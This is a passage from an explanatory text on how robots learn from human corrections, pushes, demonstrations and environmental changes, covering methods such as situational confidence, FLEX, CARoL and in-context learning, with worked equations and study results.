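A detector of teaching would also need a very low false-alarm rate, because lessons are probably rare in a home. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot observes 1,000 events in a day and 10 of them are lessons. Its detector recognises 9 of the 10 but also mistakes 5 per cent of the other 990 events for lessons. It is right about 95 per cent of the time, but only 9 of the roughly 59 lessons it reports are real. Starting each lesson with a fixed phrase such as "Remember this" would avoid most of these false alarms, but people would have to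 remember to use it.

### What people reveal without teaching

A robot that learned only when it detected teaching would have little to learn from, even if its detection were perfect, because people reveal what they want far more often than they set out to teach it. Vollmer and colleagues limited their review to explicit teaching, but they acknowledge that children learn a lot from games such as peekaboo, which have no particular content to pass on. They also note that someone could give the doll-feeding robot its demonstrations without intending to teach it.

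Nest owners mostly turned the dial because they were too hot or too cold, and some households were happy with the resulting schedule. A thermostat that learned only when it recognised that someone was teaching it would have ignored the changes made during the daughter's visit, along with nearly all the others. Similarly, a vacuuming robot that waited for "Remember this" would not learn from someone who just said "stop" every evening while reading.

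Signs that a person is teaching are more useful for deciding how much weight a robot should give the evidence than for deciding whether it should learn at all. For example, the robot that Mahzoon and colleagues built counted an experience twice if it followed eye contact and once if it didn't. A robot also needs some way to judge behaviour that nobody intended as a lesson, such as a push from someone who only wants the robot's arm out of the way.

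## A robot arm that judges whether a push is a lesson

A robot arm carrying a cup to a table comes closer to the person sitting there than she likes, so she pushes it away. The arm gives way, but for the rest of the movement it also carries the cup lower over the table, which she did not ask for. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) trace this mistake to the robot's objective, which included distance to the table but not distance to people. Her push happened to move the arm slightly closer to the table, and the robot could interpret only that part of the push.

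A robot's hypothesis space is the set of objectives it can consider when explaining what a person wants. If the real explanation lies outside that set, engineers call the space misspecified. The first Nest had a similar problem with the visiting daughter. Designers can add the distance to people once they know it matters, but Bobu and colleagues argue that any model will leave out some of the reasons why people act. So a robot needs to notice when it has no good explanation for a push.

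### Why a robot would learn from a push

Many robots that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. Under a common method called impedance control, the arm yields like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so she has to push it again the next time. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, which makes the push evidence about what they want. (The absence of a push is harder to interpret, partly because a robot's behaviour affects when people intervene, as the case of the classroom robot will show.)

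A study with ten people compared an arm that learned from a push with one that only yielded to it. Participants corrected the arm when it tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. The arm that learned required less force and less of their time. Participants rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the arm that only yielded, but did not find it more predictable. In every task, however, the robot already had the feature that needed correcting, where a feature is a measurable property of the movement, such as the cup's height above the table.

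The learning arm changes its objective and plans a new path from it. Losey and colleagues point out that pushing the arm closer to one table will also bring it closer to a second table later in the movement. If the arm learns the wrong lesson from a push, that mistake will also affect later parts of the movement.

### How one push changes the weights

The robot's objective here is a cost function, so the robot looks for the path with the lowest weighted total. After a push, the standard update is

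new weights = old weights − α(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

Φ (phi) is the feature totals along a whole path, for example the distance to the table added up over every point. The planned path is the one the robot was following before the push. The corrected path is the robot's estimate of what the person would have preferred. The robot makes it by bending the planned path in the direction of the push and spreading the change over the neighbouring points to keep the curve smooth. The learning rate, α (alpha), determines how far a single push can move the weights.

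Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distance to the table adds up to 10 along the planned path and 8 along the corrected one. If the old weight on this distance is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (8 − 10) = 0.7. The higher weight penalizes distance from the table more, so the robot plans a lower path.

The rule follows from two assumptions. One is that the person prefers the corrected path, so weights that make it cheaper than the planned path are more likely to be hers. The other is that her weights are probably close to the robot's current ones. If θ (theta) stands for the weights and ΔΦ for the change in the feature totals, the robot looks for the θ that maximises

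−θ·ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / (2α)

The first part rewards weights that fit the push, and the second penalises large changes. The maximum is at θ = θ_old − αΔΦ, which is the update above. (Losey and colleagues write the update with a plus sign because their objective is a reward that the robot maximises.) The calculation assumes that the push was about the known features.

### Why it does not help to be unsure

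A more cautious robot could track how certain it is about each weight. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) does this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot carrying coffee away from a laptop, and the push also moves it away from a nearby table. A robot that stores only its best guess will avoid both. A robot that also tracks its uncertainty can be confident about the laptop but unsure about the table, and can choose a starting position that lets it learn more from the next correction.

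This works because the robot and the person share a list of features. If the list contains only the table, the robot may be uncertain how much the person cares about the table, but it will never infer that she was concerned about her own body. It divides its belief among the explanations it has, even if all of them are wrong.

### Comparing the push with the easiest alternative

Bobu and colleagues use the effort in a push to detect when the robot has no explanation for it. They assume that people who want a particular change will make it without wasting much effort. For example, someone who wants the arm lower will press it down. A hard sideways push that also lowers the arm slightly would be an inefficient way to lower it, so the person probably wanted something else or was not correcting anything.

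To measure this, the robot records the push, u, as a list of turning forces on its joints. The effort, ‖u‖², is the sum of their squares. The robot then works out the feature totals of the corrected path and searches for u*, the push that would have produced the same totals with the least effort. If the person only wanted to change those features, the difference between ‖u‖² and ‖u*‖² is the effort she wasted.

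From this difference the robot estimates β. In the vacuuming example, the designer fixed this measure of a person's reliability in advance, but here the robot estimates it for each push. Under the model that Bobu and colleagues use, the logarithm of the probability of a push is approximately

−β(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + a constant

where k is the number of separate forces that make up a push, seven for an arm with seven joints. The first term counts against a high β, because a reliable person would seldom waste much effort. The second counts in its favour, because a reliable person's pushes cluster around the most efficient one, which makes each push in that cluster more probable. To find the β that makes the observed push most probable, the robot sets the slope of the expression to zero:

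−(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + k/(2β) = 0, and therefore β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The table compares two pushes of equal effort that lower the arm by the same amount, so the standard update would treat them the same. All the figures except k are invented, and the next paragraphs explain a step used in the last two rows.

| | Push mostly downwards | Push mostly sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of the push, ‖u‖² | 100 | 100 |
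| Effort of the easiest equivalent, ‖u*‖² | 90 | 20 |
| Wasted effort | 10 | 80 |
| β, with k = 7 | 7 / 20 = 0.35 | 7 / 160 ≈ 0.044 |
| Probability that the push is relevant | 80% | 10% |
| Rise in the weight on distance to the table | 0.16 | 0.02 |

### From β to an update

The size of β depends on the arm and on how the designers measure effort, so the robot needs examples to interpret a value such as 0.044. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew and calculated β for each. They fitted one curve to the values from relevant pushes, which are meant to correct a feature that the robot has, and another to the values from irrelevant pushes. For a new push, the robot assumes at first that relevant and irrelevant are equally likely, then compares the heights of the two curves at the new β. In the table, a value near 0.35 is four times as common among relevant pushes as among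 irrelevant ones, so the probability that the push is relevant is 80 per cent. A value near 0.044 is nine times as common among irrelevant pushes, so the probability is 10 per cent.

The robot then shrinks the standard update:

new weights = old weights − α · w · (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

w = p·L₁ / (p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₀)

Here p is the probability that the push is relevant. L₁ measures how well the change in the features fits a deliberate correction, and L₀ measures how well it fits random variation around the planned path. The table assumes that the change fits both equally well, which makes w equal to p. The standard update would have raised the weight by 0.2 after either push. The new rule raises it by 0.16 after the downward push and by 0.02 after the sideways one. If the robot is certain that a push is relevant, w is 1 and the rule becomes the standard update, and if it is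 certain that the push is irrelevant, w is 0 and the weights don't change.

The robot never asks for approval. It plans a new path within the same movement, often while the person's hand is still on the arm, so she can feel it change course and push back if the new direction is wrong. She can quickly control what the arm does next, but she doesn't learn which weight has changed or what the arm will do with another object later.

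### Two tests with people

Bobu and colleagues first checked whether β differs between relevant and irrelevant pushes. Twelve people pushed a seven-jointed arm while it carried a cup. They pushed once in each run, to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during these runs. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β would have been if the robot had known about only some of the three features. The same push could be relevant in one calculation and irrelevant in another, so differences in how people pushed could not explain any difference in β.

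On average, β was higher when the push was relevant (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). If relevance had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 17 times in 10,000. Irrelevant pushes gave values close to zero, but they still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot with the standard update would have learned something false from them. Values for relevant pushes varied widely because some people corrected the arm more efficiently than others, and the robot may misjudge a clumsy but relevant push as irrelevant. The difference in averages doesn't show how often the robot would misjudge a single push.

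In the second test, the robot could learn. Twelve people from a university campus, aged 18 to 30, each used it with both the standard update and the new one, in random order and without knowing how either worked. In two of the four tasks, the arm carried a cup too high. In the other two, it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the feature that needed correcting in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers measured regret, the difference in feature totals between the arm's path and the ideal path.

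When the robot lacked the relevant feature, regret was lower with the new method (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Being more cautious about irrelevant pushes therefore did not measurably worsen how the robot handled relevant pushes, although a study of 12 people could miss a small effect. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), for example less need to undo their own corrections. They did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted, perhaps because neither version could learn a feature it lacked.

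The study tested the arm under favourable conditions. Ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds and may have pushed more deliberately than other users would. The researchers also showed everyone the ideal path beforehand. In the tasks with a missing feature, they told participants to correct any other unwanted changes they noticed. At home, a user may have only a vague idea of the path she wants and may not notice that the arm has started to travel lower.

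### A relevant push may not be a lesson

This method treats a push as relevant if it makes sense as a correction of something the robot knows about, even if the person didn't intend to teach. For example, someone might press the arm straight down because it is blocking her view. Because that is a very efficient way to move the arm towards the table, the robot would probably estimate a high β and learn to stay low.

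The opposite mistake is also likely. A person with a tremor or limited reach may push inefficiently even when she is correcting the height, and the robot would tend to ignore her. The experiments included neither case, but the second matters in care settings, where many users have difficulty with this kind of movement. Calibrating the curves on pushes from the people who will use the robot might help.

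A high β also doesn't indicate which contexts the lesson applies to. A user who wants the cup kept low only while a child is running around the room pushes just as efficiently as one who always wants it low.

### Demonstrations and situational confidence

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the method from pushes to demonstrations. They call β the robot's situational confidence, or how much it should trust its interpretation of what the person just did. If β is low for every objective the robot can consider, the person may be acting sensibly for a reason the robot cannot represent.

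A robot can analyse demonstrations afterwards, so it has time to consider the weights and β together. The robot in this study used three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All the combinations had the same overall size, because doubling every weight and halving β would not change the predictions. For each combination and β, the robot calculated how likely a person would be to choose the demonstrated path over a sample of 1,500 others. The calculation is similar to the one for the person who stopped the vacuuming robot, but with many more options.

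Twelve people then guided the arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a shelf to just above a table with a laptop on it. They did this under four conditions.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
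| Keep the cup away from their body, sitting in a different place | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that the laptop mattered; from others, low confidence in everything |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration; the right objective from all 12 together |

The first two results are what the method should produce. In the third condition, some of the paths that avoided the person also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred that the laptop was the reason. Bobu and colleagues do not consider this entirely bad, since the arm would still move acceptably. That would presumably change once someone moved the laptop. When the robot used all 12 demonstrations, its confidence fell because the other paths had ignored the laptop. A robot at home would need similarly varied examples from its user to detect the mistake.

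In the fourth condition, the robot had the right feature, but its designers had defined it in a way that did not match how people move. The feature added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path dropped to the tabletop at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed inefficient by this measure. Low confidence can therefore mean that a feature is missing, its definition is odd, or the robot's general model of human behaviour is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of behaviour.

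They consider another limitation more fundamental. The more objectives a robot can represent, the more likely one of them will fit a given action by accident. Adding features therefore makes it harder to notice when the right one is missing, even though that happens less often. Only a larger and more varied set of examples can rule out these accidental fits, and someone who pushes the arm once a week provides few examples.

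The version for pushes also needs careful calibration of a setting that determines how much the features should vary after an irrelevant push. If the setting allows almost no variation, the robot treats even small changes as deliberate and learns from every push. It also learns from every push if the setting allows almost unlimited variation, because no particular change is then likely to be random. Bobu and colleagues could not yet choose this setting automatically.

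The best response to low confidence depends on the situation. The researchers suggest that a robot carrying something with a person could stop and ask what the person meant. An assistive robot that gets occasional corrections could ignore the ones it cannot explain and continue its task.

### Learning one feature at a time

A push can mislead even a robot that has all the right features. Someone pressing the arm towards the table may also tilt the cup by accident, and the standard update will then change the weight on the cup's angle too. Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that a person wants to change only one feature at a time.

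Ideally, the robot would calculate how its best path would change if it altered each weight in turn, then choose the weight whose effect looks most like the push. This takes too long during a movement, so the robot instead puts all the features on a common scale and updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. If a push changes the table feature by 0.4 and the cup's angle by 0.1, the robot updates only the table feature's weight. The person can still correct the angle with another push a moment later.

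In a simulation, Losey and colleagues modelled a person who wanted the cup nearer the table but tended to pull it towards herself by mistake. She had to correct the robot during an average of 5.2 time steps with the standard update and 3.6 when it learned one feature at a time. They also tested both methods with 12 people, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. When the height and the angle of the cup were both wrong, learning one feature at a time produced more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, it brought the cup's angle closer to the ideal than the standard update did, but left the height further away.

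In both tasks, the robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often when it learned one feature at a time, and participants felt they had less to undo. The force and time they needed did not differ significantly between methods. The researchers had told participants how each method learned, so some may have adapted their pushes.

This method would not have helped the person at the table, because the robot's model included only one feature that her push could change. That feature therefore changed most, and the robot would have updated it in full. Bobu and colleagues' method may also deal with some accidental changes, because it estimates β separately for each feature, and a push that tilts the cup in passing would usually be an inefficient way to tilt it.

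### Finding the feature that is missing

When the robot recognises a push as irrelevant, it can detect that it has not understood the person, but not what she meant. The method stops the arm from wrongly learning to drop towards the table, but the arm will pass just as close to her body next time, and she will have to push it again. Bobu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model, but that a single correction gives it far too little information to choose among the features that might be missing.

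A sentence can give it much more. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system called FLEX, which uses a language model to change a robot's list of features after a spoken correction. Suppose the person at the table says "Don't come so close to me!" FLEX would process this in three steps:

- **Add.** The language model judges whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new one, here the distance to the person, and writes the code to calculate it.
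- **Generalise.** The model infers a broader intention behind the words and rewrites features to match. It might extend the new feature to everyone in the room.
- **Mask.** The model goes through the list and removes features it considers irrelevant to the task.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. FLEX uses language to find out which features matter and demonstrations to find out how much.

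The paper compares FLEX with methods that make only one kind of change, scoring each path from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). In a simulated grid, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the correction required only new features, but 0.59 when the robot had to broaden an existing one. The paper reports that FLEX consistently scored higher than the alternatives across simulations and a study with a real arm. All the experiments used GPT-4o, an old model by October 2026, so newer models might interpret corrections better.

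However, the second and third steps go beyond what the person said. She may want the arm to keep its distance from her but come close to her father, who cannot reach far enough to take the cup. If FLEX removed the table from the list because she had not mentioned it, a later push towards the table would fall outside the hypothesis space, and the robot would again lack a feature it needs to explain a push. These changes affect everything the robot can learn afterwards, but FLEX does not ask the user to confirm them in any of the three steps.

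*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with features that the robot already has but has too little information about. In one example, a person demonstrates how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. Her paths pass the laptop at varying distances, which could mean that she doesn't care about the laptop or that she was too busy with the cup to attend to it. The method gives each feature its own β. If β is close to zero for the laptop, the demonstrations are about equally probable whatever weight she puts on it, so more demonstrations like these would not show whether she cares about it.

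The robot looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. It then says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations with this in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, these requests led to more accurate objectives than the alternatives Merker and colleagues tested. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also starts from features the person's teaching left unclear, but asks her for preferences instead of new demonstrations.

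Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so neither would discover by itself that the distance to people was missing. A language model can now write such a list from a description of the task and would very probably include the people nearby, so the original mistake is easier to avoid than it was in 2018. It is less likely to include something specific to one household, such as not carrying a cup over a sleeping cat, and a longer list gives the robot more ways to misinterpret a push. An estimate of β could still help the robot decide when to ask the person for a sentence of explanation. FLEX has no such trigger and relies on the user to volunteer an explanation.

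## Robots that detect a change in their surroundings

A vacuuming robot drives from a wooden floor onto a thick rug, where the same wheel command moves it only half as far. This gives it a good reason to plan its next movements differently, even though nobody has told it to stop or pushed it. It detects the change by using its sensors to compare how far it moved with how far that command usually moves it.

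### The same actions with different results

Engineers usually describe a robot's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each action. A contextual decision process is a family of such tasks. They all have the same states and actions, but the probabilities, the rewards or both depend on the context c:

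P(s′ | s, a, c) and R(s, a, c)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. P changes when the vacuuming robot reaches the rug, because "forward" now moves it less. R changes when someone sits down to read, because the same noise now disturbs a person. The robot can measure the smaller movement itself, but how much the noise matters depends on the reader.

The robot is often not told which context it is in. In *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning*, Murillo-González and Liu (2025) have the robot infer a hidden context from its own movements. They train a single model that receives the inferred context as an extra input, a slight departure from the definition above, which gives each context its own functions.

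### How a vehicle recognises its situation

Their main test robot was a small off-road vehicle. Its learning software received only estimates of the vehicle's position, orientation and speed, with no description of the ground. At each time step, the software recorded 26 numbers describing the state before a command, the command, and the state afterwards. It left out the position because it should treat mud the same way everywhere.

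Murillo-González and Liu define the robot's situation as the statistical distribution of these records. They approximate it by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ (the spread of the numbers and how they vary together). The same command produces different distributions on mulch and on concrete.

To notice a change, the software considers several possible starting points for the current situation. Let A be the joint probability of the readings and the explanation that nothing has changed since the last detected change. Let B be the total for all later starting points. The software compares

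- no change: (1 − 1/λ) · A
- change: (1/λ) · (A + B)

λ (lambda) is the number of time steps the designers expect between changes. Here it is 60, so the second quantity is larger only if B is more than 58 times A. A single bump will rarely count as a new situation unless it is extremely unlike the earlier readings. With a smaller λ, the robot would detect changes sooner but raise more false alarms. The designers face the same trade-off when choosing how much weight the vacuuming robot should give one "stop".

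After detecting a change, the robot checks whether the new situation matches one it has stored. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance between the recent readings and each stored situation. For a single number, this is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. If the vehicle usually moves 10 cm on grass, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a movement of 4 cm is at a distance of 6. The robot's calculation combines all 26 numbers and accounts for how they vary together. If the average distance to even the closest stored situation is at least 80, the robot adds the new situation to its library.

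It then reduces each situation to one number that a neural network can use:

θ = t·μ + ½ tᵀΣt

Every entry of t is 0.1, so θ depends on both the averages and the spread. Two different situations could in theory produce the same θ, but Murillo-González and Liu never saw this happen. Five neural networks take θ, the vehicle's orientation and a command, and predict how the vehicle will move. A planner uses these predictions to compare 1,500 sequences of commands at a time. The vehicle carries out the first command of the resulting plan, then plans again.

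The robot can add situations to its library only during training. In use, it picks the closest match, however poor. A robot trained on concrete would treat tiles as concrete, which should work because it moves similarly on both. On ground unlike anything in the library, its predictions would probably be poor. Murillo-González and Liu suggest that persistently uncertain or wrong predictions could trigger a safe mode or a request for human help, but they leave this for future work.

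### Hills, mud and wind

The vehicle trained in simulation on a route that included a steep, slippery slope. This was the only learning method in the comparison that completed the route within 50 attempts. The others included CaDM, which also learns to recognise changed dynamics, and a network with a memory of the last 50 time steps.

Murillo-González and Liu then ran 50 journeys on each of four simulated terrains of increasing difficulty. The table gives the percentage that reached the goal.

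| Method | Terrain 1 | Terrain 2 | Terrain 3 | Terrain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with the situation number θ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Dubins model, a simple physical formula for the vehicle's motion | 98 | 100 | 98 | 82 |
| Networks with full orientation, no θ | 68 | 64 | 86 | 56 |
| Networks with heading only, no θ | 32 | 26 | 34 | 22 |

Knowing the situation made a large difference to the networks, but their advantage over the formula was never more than two journeys in 50, and the formula needed no training.

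The situation-aware method drove a real vehicle better than the formula did on difficult ground. On a course of mulch, grass, mud and concrete, each method had ten runs, and only the situation-aware one finished them all. On a steeper hill with hidden bumps, the formula repeatedly made the vehicle roll over, and the researchers stopped that test. The situation-aware vehicle got through repeatedly, but the researchers do not give the number of runs. Without being trained to, it also reversed and tried a new angle when it was stuck, drove slowly downhill, and sped up once it detected easier ground.

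These results show that θ helps the vehicle drive, but they don't measure how reliably the vehicle detects a change. The true hidden situations were unknown, so the researchers could not measure false alarms or detection delays and relied on graphs and videos instead.

Murillo-González and Liu also simulated a drone flying through gates in changing winds. After training on 5 million recorded transitions, the version with θ earned 43.6 per cent more reward overall than the same network without it. In one of the three wind settings the advantage was 197 per cent, but this figure is misleading because both versions did worse there with more data. Both scored about 280 after training on only 100,000 transitions, but after 5 million the version with θ scored 191 and the other scored 64. Murillo-González and Liu suspect that the scores fell because the larger dataset contained more wind patterns.

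### Choosing among earlier lessons

Recognising a situation helps a robot predict its own movements. It can also help a robot that has already learned complete policies for several environments choose which to reuse in a new one. *CARoL* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this choice by comparing how well the robot's old predictions work in the new environment.

For each environment it trains in, the robot learns a policy and also a function f that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then collects some movements in the new environment and adds up the squared errors of each old function i:

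Yᵢ = Σ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − s′‖²

A small error means that actions have similar effects in both places. The robot turns the errors into weights that add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(−Yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Yⱼ)

Suppose the errors for concrete, grass and ice are 0.5, 2 and 4. The weights are then 80, 18 and 2 per cent. They would be the same if the errors were 100.5, 102 and 104, because they depend only on the differences between the errors. The weights therefore show which old environment is most similar to the new one, but not whether any of them is similar enough.

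How the robot uses the weights depends on what it learned earlier. If it has policies, it trains a new one to choose actions like theirs, and a policy with a higher weight has more influence:

loss = Σₛ Σᵢ wᵢ · D(πᵢ(s), π_new(s))

D measures how much two policies differ in the probabilities they give each action in state s. If the robot instead has value functions, Qᵢ, which estimate the total reward that will follow an action, it trains a new one towards the target

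r + γ · Σᵢ wᵢ · maxₐ Qᵢ(s′, a)

where r is the reward it has just received and γ reduces the value of later rewards. The weighted average replaces the new function's own estimate, which is still unreliable at this stage. A third version is for robots that have both. It trains a policy to resemble the old ones and to choose actions that the old value functions rate highly. A variant called CARoL+ adds ordinary trial-and-error learning from rewards in the new environment.

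### Tests of the weights

Hu and colleagues first used a simulated racing car that had learned to drive at three levels of track friction. They tested it at eight levels without giving it the friction values. Five of the eight levels are shown here.

| Friction of the new track | Weight on friction 0.5 | Weight on friction 1 | Weight on friction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
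| 1.3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 2.3 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

The policy for the nearest friction level received the most weight every time. However, a high weight does not mean the conditions are familiar. In the first row, one old policy received all the weight even though the friction of 0.2 was lower than any the car had trained on.

CARoL learned faster than the alternatives at all eight levels and usually earned the highest final reward. Policy distillation, which imitates all the old policies equally, often fluctuated more than CARoL during training and did worse on some tracks, so CARoL's weights helped somewhat.

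In a second simulation, a spacecraft had to land under different combinations of gravity and wind. CARoL again did well overall, but learning from scratch scored higher in one combination outside the range of CARoL's earlier training and in some trials of another. CARoL+ scored highest in all ten combinations, which suggests that earlier training is a good start but may not be enough in an unfamiliar environment.

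Hu and colleagues also tested a real vehicle on a course of rocks and boulders. It started with two policies from simulation, one for concrete and one for grass. A person drove it around the course 20 times to collect data for the weights, and it then practised for 80 runs, which took about 130 minutes. After this practice, it reached the goal in all five test runs, while the two original policies reached it in three and two. It was slower than both, at about 17 seconds a run, but its reward did not penalise slow driving. The researchers did not test equal weights on the real vehicle, so this result shows that the whole process worked but not how much the weighting helped.

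CARoL calculates the weights before it adapts, so it cannot respond if the ground changes during a journey.

### Adapting without retraining

A robot can also adapt with no further training of its neural network. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey led by the company Knowin AI, review systems of this kind. In their notation, the robot chooses its next actions by

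A ~ π_θ(· | h, C), with θ fixed

Here h is what the robot has observed and done in the current attempt, and C is the added context, such as a demonstration, an instruction or a record of an earlier attempt. θ is all the numbers in the network that training adjusts. A packing robot might be able to grasp every part but need a demonstration of the order in which to pack them. Fine-tuning would store that order by changing θ, whereas in-context learning would put the demonstration in C.

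Similarly, the off-road vehicle's network stays the same in use while its estimate of the situation changes. Other robots keep a running summary or search an archive of past episodes. How long the new behaviour lasts depends on where the robot keeps the information. A robot that stores a correction and retrieves it next week has made a lasting update even though its network is the same, while one that clears its memory after each task has not.

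A robot can still retrieve a memory that is no longer true. Huang and colleagues distinguish four uses of stored evidence and say when a robot should recheck the evidence for each. The household examples here are invented.

| What the evidence tells the robot | Example | Check again after |
|---|---|---|
| What the task requires | Put the plates away before the cups | A new task or correction |
| Which objects correspond to those in a demonstration | This mug takes the place of the cup | A change of object or stage |
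| How things respond physically | The wheels slip on this rug | A change of tool, material or contact |
| What has already happened | The kitchen is finished | A new action or observation, or a reset of the scene |

One event can change where objects are without changing the order in which the robot handles them. If someone moves the plates, the robot has to find them again, but it still handles them before the cups.

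### When context helps, and how to tell

According to the survey, context helps when it provides information the robot could not work out from the scene or its training. In one study of drawing, robots followed the intended strokes more closely after a demonstration than after an image of the finished picture, because the image does not show the order of the strokes. In a study of laundry folding, however, instructions in words were more reliable than demonstrations, and some robots made the wrong fold after watching one. In tests on games and simulated control, increasing the number of expert episodes from zero to 512 often made little difference.

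A robot can have a high success rate without using its context. If a table holds a cup and a saucer, the robot may put the cup on the saucer because it did so in training, whatever the demonstration showed. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the scene the same and comparing what the robot does after the correct demonstration, after no demonstration, and after a demonstration of something else it could do there. If its behaviour is the same in all three cases, the robot is ignoring the demonstration. In one benchmark, robots received alternative instructions in familiar scenes and often carried out the task they associated with the scene instead.

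For memories of earlier attempts, the survey measures the benefit at attempt n as

Δₙ = Sₙ(memory kept) − Sₙ(memory cleared)

where S is the success rate. Everything else has to be equal, including the number of earlier attempts and the starting positions of the objects. Otherwise the robot may seem to have learned when it has only had more chances. In one comparison on five real tasks, keeping a persistent memory raised success by 10 to 20 percentage points.

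Another study tested when a simulated robot should revise its record of recent events before acting. The robot succeeded in 93.2 per cent of attempts when it revised selectively, 91.5 per cent when it never revised and 91.0 per cent when it looked for a revision every time. The differences are small, but they suggest that a robot should not revise its memory at every opportunity. The studies in this section used different tasks, so their percentages cannot show which system is best.

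### What a user could approve

A robot can ask a user to approve an update only if it has one to show them. The systems in this section differ in how much they could show.

| System | What changes its behaviour in use | What a user could approve |
|---|---|---|
| CARoL | A newly trained policy | The policy, after a trial and before regular use |
| The situation-aware vehicle | A number recalculated after every reading | Limits for all situations, such as a top speed |
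| A robot with stored lessons | A note or correction in its memory | The note, before the robot keeps it |

CARoL produces a new policy at a definite time, and a person already had to drive the vehicle around the course, so an approval step would be easy to add. The situation-aware vehicle has no such point at which to ask. Most users wouldn't understand its situation number, and asking about every change would make the vehicle useless on mixed ground. A user could set limits in advance, but would have to foresee what might go wrong. Someone who lets a robot "adapt to the floor" may not expect it to reverse towards them when it gets stuck.

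Stored lessons are easier to inspect. Huang and colleagues describe a general procedure in which a system proposes a change to its stored notes or programs, checks it, and keeps the old version if the check fails. The system validates the change itself, but a user could decide instead. One robot in the survey reached for some scissors that belonged in a closed drawer, and a person told it to open the drawer first. Most people could judge a lesson such as "Open the drawer before picking up the object."

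Even if the user approves that sentence, the robot's later behaviour could vary, because the neural network has to interpret the note on each new occasion. It might apply the note to a cupboard or to a drawer that is already open. If the manufacturer replaces the network, the same note could lead to different behaviour. A user who had approved the note would have no reason to look at it again. Huang and colleagues raise the related question of whether earlier teaching still governs a robot's behaviour after its network is replaced.

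### A detected change is not a request

A robot using any of these methods cannot tell from a physical change alone that the user wants something different. If the vacuuming robot detects its wheels slipping on a new rug, its readings will be the same whether the owner wants the rug cleaned thoroughly or left alone, so collecting more of them would not help.

Both 2025 systems avoid this problem by keeping the goal the same. Hu and colleagues assume that every environment has the same reward function. Murillo-González and Liu's framework allows rewards to depend on the hidden situation, but their planner's objective is always to get close to the goal and avoid obstacles. When the vehicle slows down on a hill, it changes only how it pursues that objective.

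When someone sits down to read, vacuuming becomes less welcome, but a robot vacuum's wheels turn exactly as before. A robot that monitors only its own movements would not detect the change.

Huang and colleagues treat the intended task and the physical response as things that can change independently. For example, an unfamiliar fabric may need the same fold but more force. They recommend that a robot ask a clarifying question if it does not know the goal, and make a test movement if it does not know how an object will respond. On the new rug, the robot could drive forward a few centimetres to measure the slip, but it would have to ask the owner whether to clean the rug at all, since the owner may never have had a reason to mention it.

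## Robots that ask only when they are unsure

If a vacuuming robot asked its owner about every rug, chair, cable and visitor, the owner would probably switch it off. Robots that ask questions therefore need a rule for when to ask. Under the simplest rules, the robot asks when its confidence falls below a set limit. Other rules have it estimate whether an answer would be worth the interruption.

### A robot that checks whether it has found a face

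Tibi, a mobile robot from 2013, learned to recognise the face of the person in front of it. *Robot Interactive Learning through Human Assistance*, by Ferrer, Garrell and colleagues, describes how it approached people, told them it was trying to learn faces and invited them to help. It then asked questions such as "Is your face inside the rectangle?", and the person answered yes or no on a keyboard or touchscreen.

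The robot's model of a face consists of many small tests called ferns. Each fern compares the brightness of a few pairs of points in the image, which gives a pattern such as 0-1-0. The robot counts how often each pattern has appeared in images of the face and of the background. If a pattern has appeared in eight face images and two background images, that fern gives a probability of 0.8 that the image shows the face. The robot averages the probabilities from all the ferns to get its confidence, and counts anything above 0.5 as a face.

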